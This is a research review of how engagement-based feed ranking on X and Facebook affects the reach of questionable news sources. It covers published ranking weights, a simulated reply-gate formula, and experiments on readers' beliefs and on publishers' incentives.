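The researchers then matched the headlines to 180,758 news tweets from the timelines of 819 American users. In one analysis they adjusted for the user's number of followers, and in the other they used user fixed effects. The table shows how much more engagement biased tweets had than unbiased ones:

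| Type of bias | Reaction | Adjusting for followers | User fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Likes | 8% | 9% |
| Subjective | Replies | 5% | 4% |
| Subjective | Retweets | 43% | 19% |
| Objective | Likes | 3% | 10% |
| Objective | Replies | 2% | 5% |
| Objective | Retweets | 37% | 35% |

These percentages are approximate conversions of the published coefficients, assuming natural logarithms. All twelve differences are positive and statistically significant, and they are much larger for retweets than for likes or replies.

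However, the fixed effects may control for less than they seem to. Verma and Jaidka describe the tweets as retweets taken from the users' timelines, and X normally attaches the original post's counts to a retweet. If the analysis used those counts, the fixed effects control for differences between the users who retweeted the posts, but not between the accounts that originally posted them. Biased posts could then have more engagement partly because they came from larger or more popular accounts.

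The results also can't show whether missing attribution matters by itself. GPT-3.5 labeled 33,669 headlines as having slant added by editors but only 1,425 as having a source left out, so slant probably has far more influence on the "objective" figures. The safest reading is that slant and emotive wording are associated with higher engagement even when nearly all the headlines come from credible outlets. Slant was also associated with higher engagement in Italian vaccine news.

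### Clickbait in experiments and on real platforms

Clickbait is writing designed to make people click, often by exaggerating or holding back the main fact. In an experiment reported in *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, 2026), 203 adults said they would be less likely to engage with clickbait posts than with plainly written ones. They saw mock social media posts, some true and some false, each written in one of the two styles, and rated how likely they would be to like, comment on or share each one.

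Participants said they were unlikely to engage with any of the posts, and even less likely if a post was clickbait. They also intended to engage less with false posts overall, but were no less willing to share them. The sharing result agrees with the outrage experiment and with Pennycook and colleagues' experiment. In all of these experiments, people seem about as willing to share false stories as true ones, which doesn't mean they prefer false ones.

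Clickbait also made posts seem less truthful and credible, and it hurt accurate posts more than false ones. A reliable outlet that copies the style may therefore lose some of its readers' trust. In an experiment by De Bruyn, Mukherjee and Dutta, people shared highly emotional headlines more, but the researchers argue that clickbait can put some readers off sharing because they see it as an attempt to manipulate them.

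*Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X* (2025) examined 25,600 tweets from news outlets including BuzzFeed and the Los Angeles Times. The more of ten sensationalist features a tweet had, the more likes it tended to get.

People may not admit in a survey that they like clickbait, or may not know that they do. Having to rate every post also makes them think about posts they would normally scroll past. Surveys also count every participant equally, while like counts mostly reflect the people who react most often. In Vijaykumar's experiment, engagement with clickbait dropped mainly among participants who knew more about how the news media work. If people who know less about this produce more of the reactions on a platform, clickbait could get high engagement there even though the average person dislikes it.

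Real posts also show how many likes and shares they already have. Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation*, tested the effect of these counts with an online game that imitates a news feed and gives each article a random number of likes and shares. About 8,600 people played it. The higher the number, the more often players liked or shared the article and the less often they chose to fact-check it. The relationship was more consistent for questionable sources (a rank correlation of 0.97) than for mainstream ones (0.66). Some of the engagement on a real platform may therefore be a response to earlier engagement, which an experiment without realistic counts would miss.

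Logged behaviour predicts what a ranker will learn better than stated intentions do. But sensationalist outlets may simply have followers who react more, so the experiments are better evidence of why people react. None of these clickbait results measures clicks, and a headline could easily get people to open an article they then don't want to share.

### Style as a route to falsehood

A preference for outrage can produce an engagement gap between questionable and reliable sources even if nobody prefers falsehood. Suppose that calm posts average 100 reactions and outrageous ones average 125, whether or not they are true. If 60% of questionable posts and 30% of reliable posts are outrageous, questionable posts will average 115 reactions and reliable ones 107.5. This 7% gap is the same size as the one Mosleh and colleagues found.

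A ranker trained on these reactions would learn to promote outrage. If there are ten reliable posts for every questionable one, questionable posts make up 9% of all posts but 17% of the outrageous ones, so a feed filled with outrageous posts would contain almost twice the usual share of questionable material. It would also include angry reports of real scandals and leave out dull falsehoods. Removing every questionable source would not stop the ranker from picking the most outrageous posts from the reliable ones.

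A developer also can't simply treat a particular writing style as a sign of unreliability. Francis (2024), in *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics*, compared the language of 41,172 North American articles on five subjects. Credible news was much more narrative than non-credible news on the economy, but slightly less narrative on health. In sports, the two differed little in style. The Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy* reports that mainstream headlines have also become more like clickbait over time, and warns that this makes reputable and manipulative content harder to tell apart.

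News may be able to keep readers' interest without the divisive style. Trattner (2026), in *Disse nyhetene klikker vi lettest på* ("The news we click on most readily"), reports that people found AI-rewritten headlines less polarising but were no less interested.

Still, readers' taste for novelty and outrage gives false stories an indirect advantage. Reporters are limited to what happened, but someone who invents a story can make it as surprising or outrageous as they like. If a developer rewards a text-generating system for producing surprise and outrage, training could push it towards false claims even if readers don't react more to falsehood as such.

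## How a feed's ranking formula changes the gap

A platform can change how much exposure questionable sources get, without checking their stories, by changing how it turns predicted reactions into a ranking. The effect was small in a simulation of X's feed, where a new formula reduced questionable posts' share of exposure by 5 to 8%. It was large when Facebook decided to show people less news of any kind, and low-quality outlets lost the lead in reactions per post that they had held around elections.

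### From candidates to a score

X fills its For You feed, the one people see by default, in stages. It gathers candidate posts, a simple model discards the less promising ones, and a large neural network, the ranker, predicts the user's reactions to the rest. In 2023, the ranker based its predictions on several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and earlier engagement. X then combines the predictions into one score:

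S = Σ wₖ pₖ.

Here *pₖ* is the probability of reaction *k*, such as a like, and *wₖ* is the weight X gives to that reaction.

When X, then called Twitter, published much of this system in March 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The highest weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, according to Social Media Today. In January 2026, X published a new version, which it says is built around a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) adapted from the language model Grok. X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

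The new weight for a reply was 5.0, while reposts and likes kept their old weights. *X published the real rules of reach*, by the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), lists the other weights, including 5.0 for quoting a post, 20 for copying its link and −234 for reporting it.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular user will react, not the number of people who already have. The conclusion people quickly reached, that one report cancels out 468 likes, is therefore wrong. A 0.1% chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it. So a questionable post can score badly for people who would report it and well for its fans.

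After adding up a post's score, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account, so the post needs a score a third higher to rank level with an original post from a followed account. This probably hurts questionable accounts more, since those in the SIMODS sample got about five times as many views per follower on X as reliable ones and so presumably depend more on views from people who don't follow them. Another adjustment puts newsrooms that post often at a disadvantage. If several posts by one author are competing for the same feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%.

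These numbers soon go out of date. In late 2026, an X user named Mick read the code with AI help and put the weight of a like at 0.708 (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). The code can also remove the points for predicted replies from posts that fish for replies, but X hasn't published the last setting needed to tell whether this is active.

### Two posts scored by hand

Suppose that X has to choose between an angry slogan and a long explanation, and predicts these reactions from one user:

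| | Slogan | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of a repost | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a like | 50% | 20% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.27 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.72 | 0.54 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.69 |
| Score with the 2026 weights | 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.35 |

The slogan ranks higher with both sets of weights, although the user is only half as likely to reply to it. In a weighted sum, enough likes can always make up for fewer replies. It takes 27 percentage points of like probability to offset one percentage point of reply probability with the 2023 weights, and ten with the 2026 weights.

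A weighted sum lets a post make up for few replies with many likes, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility". They argue that this helps questionable sources, whose posts attract many one-click reactions but relatively few replies. New weights change how many likes count as much as one reply, but they can't stop likes from making up for missing replies. Li and Gao also prove that any formula with fixed exchange rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so by testing many sets of weights they in effect test all such formulas.

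### Replies to questionable and reliable links

Li and Gao tested whether questionable posts attract fewer replies, using 40.3 million tweets about the American election posted between May and November 2024. They labelled a tweet questionable if it linked to a site on the Iffy+ list, and reliable if it linked to one on their own list of mainstream outlets from across the political spectrum. Only 2.2% of the tweets got a label, with 0.82% labelled questionable and 1.38% reliable.

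Reliable tweets attracted more engagement overall, so the researchers compared 3,116 questionable tweets with 6,853 reliable ones that had the same total engagement:

| Average per tweet | Questionable | Reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reposts | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Replies as a share of replies, reposts and quotes | 33.0% | 46.4% |

The difference in shares looks large partly because the total leaves out likes. If we include likes and divide the averages, replies make up about 12% of the reactions to questionable tweets and 15% of those to reliable ones. On average, a reliable tweet gets half a reply more and half a repost fewer than a questionable one.

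Li and Gao treat replies and quotes as signs of slow, reflective thinking and likes and reposts as signs of fast, automatic thinking, because writing a response takes more effort than a click. But an angry reply also takes effort, and McLoughlin and colleagues found more outrage in responses to questionable links than in responses to reliable ones. Li and Gao's own check is ambiguous. Of the features they examined, the author's follower count and the number of lists the author appeared on were most strongly associated with replies. Angry or disgusted language was only very weakly associated with reposts. A high share of replies may therefore mean that the author is well known rather than that readers thought carefully.

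### A simulated feed

Outsiders can't test a new formula on X's users, so Li and Gao built a smaller version of the 2023 ranker and trained it on the election tweets. It uses 18 facts about the author, the tweet and the time of posting to predict replies, quotes, reposts and likes. Their program then gives each tweet exposures in proportion to its score, about 101 for a tweet with the median score. Next, it draws the number of reactions at random. Most tweets get none, as on X, and the rest get numbers that vary widely around the number of exposures multiplied by the predicted probability of a reaction.

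The simulated tweets resembled the real ones in average replies (8.9 versus 8.2), total engagement, share of replies and time of peak activity. The match on replies is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because Li and Gao set its parameters to fit the real reply counts.

Comparing the simulated exposure with X's view counts is a better test, since the researchers hadn't fitted the simulation to those counts. Across 18,884 labelled tweets, questionable tweets got 20.6% of the real views and 22.1% of the simulated exposure.

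In the real view data, a questionable tweet got on average a third as many views as a reliable one (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.51), which is also evidence against the claim that X shows people questionable posts more than reliable ones. This is compatible with the SIMODS finding that questionable accounts get more views per follower, because reliable accounts tend to have far more followers and the election figures don't adjust for that.

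### Why most new weights favour questionable posts

Li and Gao define the gap as the average exposure of questionable tweets minus that of reliable ones. This number seems to start out negative, because reliable tweets get more exposure on average. A formula that they say "narrows" the gap therefore shifts exposure towards reliable tweets and extends their lead, and one that "widens" the gap does the reverse.

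They tried 2,083 ways of dividing the weight among the four reactions, and 74.3% of them moved exposure towards questionable tweets. The ranker's average predictions for the tweets with equal engagement suggest why:

| Predicted chance | Questionable | Reliable | Weight in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 23.8% | 28.2% | 13.5 |
| Quote | 10.3% | 11.6% | 2.0 |
| Repost | 32.3% | 30.3% | 1.0 |
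| Like | 48.5% | 46.6% | 0.5 |

(Twitter published no weight for quotes in 2023, so Li and Gao chose 2.0.)

Reliable tweets have their largest advantage in replies, which already get 13.5 of the 17 points of weight. Most other ways of dividing the points take weight from replies and give some of it to reposts and likes, where questionable tweets are ahead. Halving the weight of a reply moved exposure towards questionable tweets.

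Going further in the other direction also gains little. When Li and Gao set the weights of reposts and likes to zero, exposure moved towards reliable tweets by only 6.9% as much as under their best alternative formula. Reposts and likes had contributed only about an eighth of an average score. The most effective set of weights achieved 74.6% of that formula's effect, but it counted only quotes, which would make a very different feed.

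The weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference in the simulation, although the weight of a reply had fallen by almost two-thirds. X had made quotes worth as much as replies, so the two together still had 87% of the weight on these four reactions, compared with 91% before. The actual effect on X could differ because the simulation omits mutes, reports and link copying, which has the highest positive weight in the new list. If people often copy links to alarming stories to send to friends, for example, the new weights could help questionable sources.

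### Requiring replies before likes count in full

Li and Gao's best alternative keeps the weights but adds a gate, which reduces the score of any tweet with few predicted replies and quotes:

gated score = S × 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/c)).

*R* is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and *c* sets how gradually the gate opens. A tweet at the threshold keeps half its score, one well above it keeps nearly all, and one well below it loses most.

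In the main test, θ was 1 and *c* was 0.5. With these settings and the 2023 weights, the invented slogan has an *R* of 0.27 and keeps 19% of its score, which falls from 0.72 to 0.14. The explanation has an *R* of 0.54 and keeps 29% of its score, which falls from 0.69 to 0.20. The explanation now ranks first, because the slogan's likes no longer make up for its lack of replies.

In the simulation, 63.4% of questionable tweets lost more than half their score, compared with 47.3% of reliable ones. The total effect on exposure was modest. Questionable tweets' share of exposure fell by 5.0% in relative terms with θ at 1, and by 8.1% with θ at 2. The corresponding gains for reliable tweets imply that this share fell from about 44% to about 42% with θ at 1, and to about 40% with θ at 2.

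Only part of this effect comes from the difference between replies and likes. For comparison, Li and Gao built a gate that held back tweets with few predicted likes and reposts. It also moved exposure towards reliable tweets, by 12.1 exposures less than the reply gate, whose effect was 37.8 exposures in the main test. About two-thirds of the reply gate's effect therefore seems to come from reliable tweets attracting more reactions of every kind.

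The gate could make even less difference on X than in the simulation. It mostly reordered tweets in the middle of the ranking, and the same tweets made up the top 10% with and without it. In the simulation, a tweet ranked in the middle still gets some exposure. X's finished feed has only 35 posts, chosen from a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so a user may never see the part of the ranking that the gate changes.

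Li and Gao also conclude that the gate wouldn't reduce a platform's engagement. In the simulation, expected engagement per exposure rose by about 17% with θ at 1. But this calculation uses the same predictions that determine who gets the exposure, so it depends on the ranker correctly predicting how people will react.

The gate doesn't identify false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. The result was similar for 851 tweets with Community Notes, the fact-checking notes that X users write. Li and Gao also trained a small text classifier on the 400 ratings and gave it a low weight in the formula. This pushed misleading tweets down while preserving most of the gate's effect, but 400 tweets is very little data for deciding what millions of people see.

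Several features of real feeds are missing from the simulation:

- A repost doesn't show the tweet to anyone new, so the simulation can't test how a small advantage grows as people pass a story on.
- Nobody retrains the ranker on the reactions that the new feed produces. Over time, those reactions could strengthen or undo the first effect.
- The ranker knows nothing about the person reading. It can't learn that one user loves a conspiracy site and another would report it, which is much of what X's ranker is for.

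Outsiders may soon be able to study X's ranking formula better. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker themselves. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing part of the code makes the feed much easier to understand, since Grok's role in ranking posts was uncertain.

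X has built a cruder rule of its own. According to Mick, the code contains a 70% cut, currently switched off, for strangers' posts that get more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. Among the election tweets with equal engagement, questionable ones averaged about 46 reposts per 100 likes and reliable ones about 40, so a threshold of 7 would probably catch most political news links of either kind.

### Audits of X's real feed

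Researchers can also look for amplification by comparing what X has shown people with a baseline, such as a chronological feed or the views that similar posts received. *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content* (Corsi, 2024) compared the views of tweets with similar engagement from authors with similar followings. Tweets with links to questionable sites got more views overall, mainly because of a group of very popular tweets by accounts with large followings.

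That doesn't conflict with the lower average views in the election data, because only one of the comparisons adjusts for the author's audience. It is still weak evidence of what the ranker did, because views and engagement affect each other and two authors with equally large followings may have very different followers.

Most other audits have grouped posts by something other than reliability. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) audited X for political bias during the 2024 election. Earlier audits that Li and Gao cite found that the feed amplified right-leaning politics and favoured emotional and toxic posts. The finding on emotional posts fits the idea that questionable sources benefit from their style, but it doesn't show that X favours their posts over equally emotional ones from reliable outlets.

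### When Facebook showed people less news

Facebook made a much bigger change than any reweighting in the X simulation. In February 2021, it announced tests of a feed with less news and political content. By July 2022, it had applied the policy worldwide. It tightened the policy in 2023 and announced its end in January 2025.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tracked the Facebook pages of 40 national American news outlets from January 2016 to 13 February 2025. The outlets published 5.2 million posts in that time and received 7.9 billion reactions. The researchers used a statistical method to find the dates when reactions shifted, then estimated how many reactions a typical post by a typical outlet received in each period, so that a few huge outlets wouldn't skew the result.

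Reactions per post fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024. This matches the fall from about 2,400 in the period that included the 2020 election to about 520 in the lowest period, which began in June 2023. The election period was a peak, and the fall was about two-thirds when measured from the period just before the election period, when posts averaged about 1,550 reactions.

Fewer posts or a general loss of interest in Facebook can't easily explain a drop this large. The news outlets kept posting at a fairly stable rate, and reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of restaurant chains and sports leagues, rose by 78%. The two sharpest falls in news reactions also came close to the dates when Facebook extended or tightened the policy. Talaga and colleagues used reactions, which they had checked against post views, as a stand-in for how many people saw the news.

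Over the whole nine years, low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post, compared with 1,433 for medium-quality and 915 for high-quality outlets. Under the policy, all three groups fell to similar levels. Low-quality outlets must have lost a larger share of their reactions, because an equal percentage cut would have left them with about three times as many per post as high-quality outlets.

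The policy may not explain all of that extra loss. The differences between the groups were statistically significant only around presidential elections, and the fall began just after one. Facebook also took separate measures against misinformation in these years, which would have hurt low-quality outlets even if Facebook had left other news alone.

Reactions to news then rose again, from about 630 per post to about 1,190, and only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The timing makes it hard to tell whether the policy had been holding these outlets back. The estimated date of the rise is 9 December 2024, four weeks before the announcement, although the margin of error extends to 12 January. The data end about five weeks after the announcement, and those weeks include Donald Trump's inauguration and a relaxation of Facebook's moderation rules. Talaga and colleagues say they can't separate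 the effect of the new feed from that of the political events.

The study shows that a gap in reactions per post can almost disappear while the outlets keep posting as before. But a ranker learns from how likely people are to react to a post they see, and the study can't show whether that likelihood fell for low-quality posts.

### News that Facebook shows and news that people choose

Researchers can also look for an effect of the feed by comparing the news people see on Facebook with the news they read elsewhere. For *A Comparative Study of News Exposure and Consumption On and Off Facebook*, Amieur, Chouaki and colleagues (2025) recruited 642 Americans between November 2020 and February 2021. A browser extension recorded the news posts that appeared in their Facebook feeds and the news articles they opened on other sites.

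Questionable sources accounted for 5.9% of the 123,995 news posts on Facebook and 2.6% of the 70,587 articles that people opened elsewhere. For 22% of the participants, the share on Facebook was twice the share elsewhere. Even so, the typical participant saw little questionable news in either place, with a median share of 2% on Facebook and zero elsewhere. The participants weren't representative of Americans, and the extension covered only desktop computers.

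The difference between 5.9% and 2.6% doesn't measure what the ranking algorithm added, because the posts on Facebook also came from friends, advertisements and pages the participants had chosen to follow. The study also compares posts that passed across a screen, typically for about 6 seconds, with articles that people chose to open and typically spent 40 seconds on. A questionable headline that someone scrolls past on Facebook counts toward the 5.9%, while one on another website counts toward the 2.6% only if the person opens the article.

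Participants who read more questionable news outside Facebook tended to see more of it on Facebook later, even after Amieur and colleagues accounted for which news the participants had read on Facebook. Facebook may have learned about their outside reading from its tracking tools on news sites, or the participants may have had friends with similar tastes.

A fairer test would show the same people a feed without the ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that did this during the 2020 election by moving randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

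Facebook's ranking as a whole was therefore reducing people's exposure to questionable sources at the time. Ranking by engagement may still have increased that exposure, because the normal feed also included Facebook's penalties for low-quality content, and the experiment removed both at once. Even so, removing the ranker isn't a reliable way to reduce exposure to questionable news. On Mastodon, which has no engagement ranking, questionable links still got more reactions than reliable links posted by the same person.

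## Effects of the gap on readers' beliefs and on what publishers produce

When researchers removed most posts by questionable sources from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months, those people's beliefs didn't measurably change. A feed that leans slightly towards such sources therefore probably does the average reader little harm in the short run. Engagement ranking could still do harm if publishers learn from it what gets reactions and change the news they produce for everyone, but there is much less evidence about this effect.

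### Taking questionable sources out of the feed

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from the 2020 American election in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms and gave sources "strikes" when its outside fact-checkers rated their posts as misinformation. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), the researchers counted a source as untrustworthy if it had at least two strikes.

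Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw. But exposure was very uneven. About 23% of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, received 80% of it, and untrustworthy sources made up at least 14% of what the most exposed 2.5% saw there. AdNews also reports that most exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshared posts. This limits how much of the exposure can be blamed on the algorithm, although the algorithm also decides which posts from followed accounts appear near the top.

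Nearly 16,000 volunteers took part in the experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, the platforms removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feed, which cut exposure in the feed by about 70%. Total views of such posts fell by only about 54% (from 5.6 to 2.6 a day on Facebook and from 22.9 to 10.6 on Instagram), probably because people also came across these sources outside the feed.

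The researchers chose ten outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick out interesting results afterwards. These included belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, trust in the media and political polarisation. None of the ten changed measurably, even among people who had seen the most content from untrustworthy sources before the experiment.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

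The experiment was big enough to detect quite small average effects. With about 8,000 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between the groups is roughly

1.96 × √(1/8,000 + 1/8,000) ≈ 0.03

standard deviations. This is only a rough guide, since the real margins depend on how the researchers weighted and adjusted the data, and they would be wider for each platform separately.

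The evidence about the heaviest consumers is much weaker. If 2.5% of the participants (about 400 people) were as heavily exposed as the top 2.5% of users, the margin of error for that group would be about 0.2 standard deviations. An effect of that size in this group alone would move the overall average by 0.005 standard deviations, far too little to detect, even though 2.5% of Facebook's American adult accounts is nearly 6 million.

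The change in people's feeds was also small. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the experiment removed about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, and about 12 of 1,050 on Instagram. These are averages, and the median Instagram user would see only about one such post among 1,050, so the experiment removed almost nothing from many participants' feeds.

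Rizoiu also objects that the control group wasn't using ordinary Facebook. From about early November, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures against falsehoods, and a re-analysis of a companion study estimated that they cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. This seems fairly minor here, since the experiment might otherwise have removed four posts a day instead of three. It matters more for Guess and colleagues' experiment, in which people with a chronological feed saw more from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's usual ranking may have held those sources back less than that result suggests, and *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises the study for ignoring the emergency changes.

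The experiment counted anything the fact-checkers missed as trustworthy. For Covid vaccines, UTS cites an estimate that misleading material that fact-checkers hadn't flagged had 46 times the total impact of the flagged material. Both groups therefore still saw plenty of misleading content, perhaps including true articles that people used to mislead, like the vote-by-mail report that Goel and colleagues found. This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a test of misinformation in general, but it is a weaker objection if the question is how known repeat offenders affect their readers.

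Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that there was no effect because people who encounter this content already hold strong views and may look for material that supports them. If so, removing some of it for three months would change little. Her explanation fits the finding that people mostly saw sources they followed, but it doesn't explain how they came to hold those views.

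Meta paid for recruitment and data collection, and 12 of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics had the final say over the text. Meta has since ended the American fact-checking programme behind the strikes, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure could increase considerably. Their experiment reduced exposure that was already low for most people, so it can't show what a large increase would do.

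### Feed experiments that did change beliefs

Other changes to people's feeds have affected their opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. This shift doesn't show that they became misinformed, and the experiment changed the whole ranking, not just the placement of questionable sources.

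*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* directly measured the accuracy of participants' beliefs in a preregistered experiment that compared several algorithms for choosing posts. Personalised engagement ranking promoted posts that participants viewed favourably, but it left them with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any of the other algorithms did.

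Politicians may influence readers as much as news outlets do. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used a mobile app to hide political leaders' posts from randomly chosen X users. They report that this made the users less susceptible to misinformation and led them to share less low-credibility content.

Adding reliable news also seems to help. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* describes an experiment in which social media users who were given an incentive to follow news became more knowledgeable, more accurate in their beliefs and more trusting. A feed that leans towards questionable sources may therefore do some of its harm by crowding out reliable ones. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to detect this, because removing 3 posts out of 250 makes little room for more news.

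### Time on social media and telling true from false

Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, found no sign that people did worse at recognising falsehoods after using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram more. They surveyed one panel of Americans five times around the 2020 election, and another seven times about Covid between December 2020 and June 2021. They also had tracking data from the devices of 624 people in the election panel and 1,010 in the Covid panel.

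Before each survey, the researchers picked news stories that had high engagement on social media and a central claim they could classify as true or false. Participants then rated short statements of these claims from "definitely true" to "definitely false". From the ratings, the researchers calculated each person's sensitivity, which is 1 for someone who sorts the claims perfectly and 0.5 for someone who does no better than chance. The average was about 0.75 in both panels.

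Li and colleagues' statistical model separates differences between people from changes in the same person over time, much as user fixed effects do. No measure of use was associated with a significant fall in sensitivity, even among people who called the platform their most important source of news. The only significant associations were positive, with people who reported more YouTube use slightly better at telling true from false in both panels (coefficients of 0.011 and 0.008), as were those who reported more Twitter use in the Covid panel (0.008). These associations disappeared in the tracking data, and Li and colleagues suspect they come from errors in how people report their own use.

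The study is better evidence about social media in general than about questionable sources, because people spend little of their time on a platform looking at such sources. Among 100 extra Facebook posts, the median user would see about one from an untrustworthy source, along with others that might inform them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results could differ for the small group that consumes most of the false material. Their tracking also covered only the week or month the stories came from, so it would miss beliefs that form slowly over years.

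### What ranking may teach publishers

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that studies of individual readers overlook how engagement ranking also changes what people post. Ranking gives some messages more attention, and people who post learn from this which messages spread. Over time, their posts change the supply of information for everyone, including readers who use a chronological feed. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with the conditions that determine which organisms survive.

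An experiment that compares readers can't detect this. Suppose that a person's beliefs depend on *x*, the number of questionable posts they see, and on *S*, the quality of the news that publishers produce:

belief = a·x + b·S.

Both groups read news from the same publishers, so *S* is the same for both and cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. The difference depends only on *a*, even if *b* is much larger. Hiding posts from 8,000 people also gives a publisher with a million followers no reason to do anything differently.

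Clementson starts from two experiments. Guess and colleagues found no measurable change in several political attitudes among Facebook and Instagram users, while Gauthier and colleagues did find a change among users of X. Together, the experiments show that effects on readers vary between platforms, populations and moments. Clementson argues, correctly, that such mixed findings can coexist with serious risks to the supply of news. But both experiments measured readers, so they don't show that any publisher changed what it produced.

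*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network, in which engagement ranking distorted what people learned about social norms. The Max Planck Society found that mainstream headlines have become more like clickbait. This would be expected if publishers learned from engagement, though they could have learned it from clicks on their own websites.

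When Facebook cut back on news, outlets kept posting at much the same rate despite getting far fewer reactions. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that publishers respond to engagement. It suggests that they don't quickly change how much they post, though they may still have changed their subjects or wording.

Publishers may also respond differently to the same audience reactions. In the model by Stewart and colleagues, a site that wants to spread falsehoods saves most of them for times of high engagement. A site that only wants traffic would presumably copy whatever did well recently. The harm engagement ranking does to the supply of news could therefore depend on how many publishers want money or attention and how many have an agenda.

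### Advertising revenue and new followers

Publishers have a stronger reason to chase engagement if the platform pays them for views. Science Feedback checked whether accounts in its SIMODS sample seemed to receive a share of advertising revenue. It included only accounts that had recently posted suitable content and had enough activity and viewers to qualify. On YouTube, 83 of 103 eligible questionable channels (81%) appeared to receive revenue, compared with 100 of 111 reliable ones (90%). On Facebook, the figures were 11 of 51 (22%) and 73 of 144 (51%). The other four platforms provided no usable data.

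Questionable publishers can earn money from their videos, especially on YouTube, but they are less likely to do so than reliable ones. The difference on YouTube is small enough that it could be due to chance. The Facebook figures come from lists that cover only advertising on videos and short clips, so they miss other ways of earning money there. None of the figures show how much publishers earned, and the platforms hadn't answered Science Feedback's requests for that information.

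One of its examples shows how cheaply a publisher can respond to such an incentive. A YouTube channel that earns advertising revenue posts only AI-generated videos of a fictitious "Dr. Isabela Navarro". One of them, which claims that honey can raise testosterone in humans, had 61,700 views. AI-generated images or video appeared in 19% of the false or misleading posts in the YouTube sample and 24% of those on TikTok. A publisher with such low production costs can try many claims and repeat the ones that get views, though these figures don't show that ranking caused anyone to make the videos.

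Followers are another reward. Science Feedback tracked accounts from its first measurement between March 2025 and February 2026, and calculated their average growth per month:

| Platform | Questionable | Reliable |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.4% (1.0–1.8) | 0.4% (0.2–0.6) |
| Facebook | 3.8% (2.0–6.6) | 1.9% (1.4–2.5) |
| Instagram | 3.2% (2.1–4.5) | 2.7% (2.2–3.3) |
| LinkedIn | 2.1% (1.3–3.1) | 1.8% (1.3–2.6) |
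| YouTube | 1.5% (1.0–2.2) | 1.6% (1.2–2.0) |
| TikTok | 1.6% (1.1–2.2) | 4.3% (3.2–5.5) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The difference is statistically significant only on X and TikTok, where it runs in opposite directions. Science Feedback mentions X as an exception in its summary but leaves out TikTok, where reliable accounts grew almost three times as fast.

The result for X fits the supply argument, since a publisher there could reasonably conclude that questionable material attracts followers. But questionable accounts on X are much smaller on average. A questionable account with the average 115,000 followers would gain about 1,600 a month at 1.4%, while a reliable account with the average 1,029,000 would gain about 4,100 at 0.4%. At these rates, the questionable account would take about 18 years to catch up. Small accounts may also grow by a given percentage more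 easily, whatever they post.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Testing the supply argument requires comparing publishers. For example, a platform could pick outlets at random and, for a year, stop using predicted engagement to rank their posts in any user's feed. If publishers learn what to produce from how their posts are ranked, these outlets should gradually publish fewer outrageous or false stories than the rest. The test would work best with outlets that get most of their readers from that platform, because other outlets would still be learning from engagement elsewhere.

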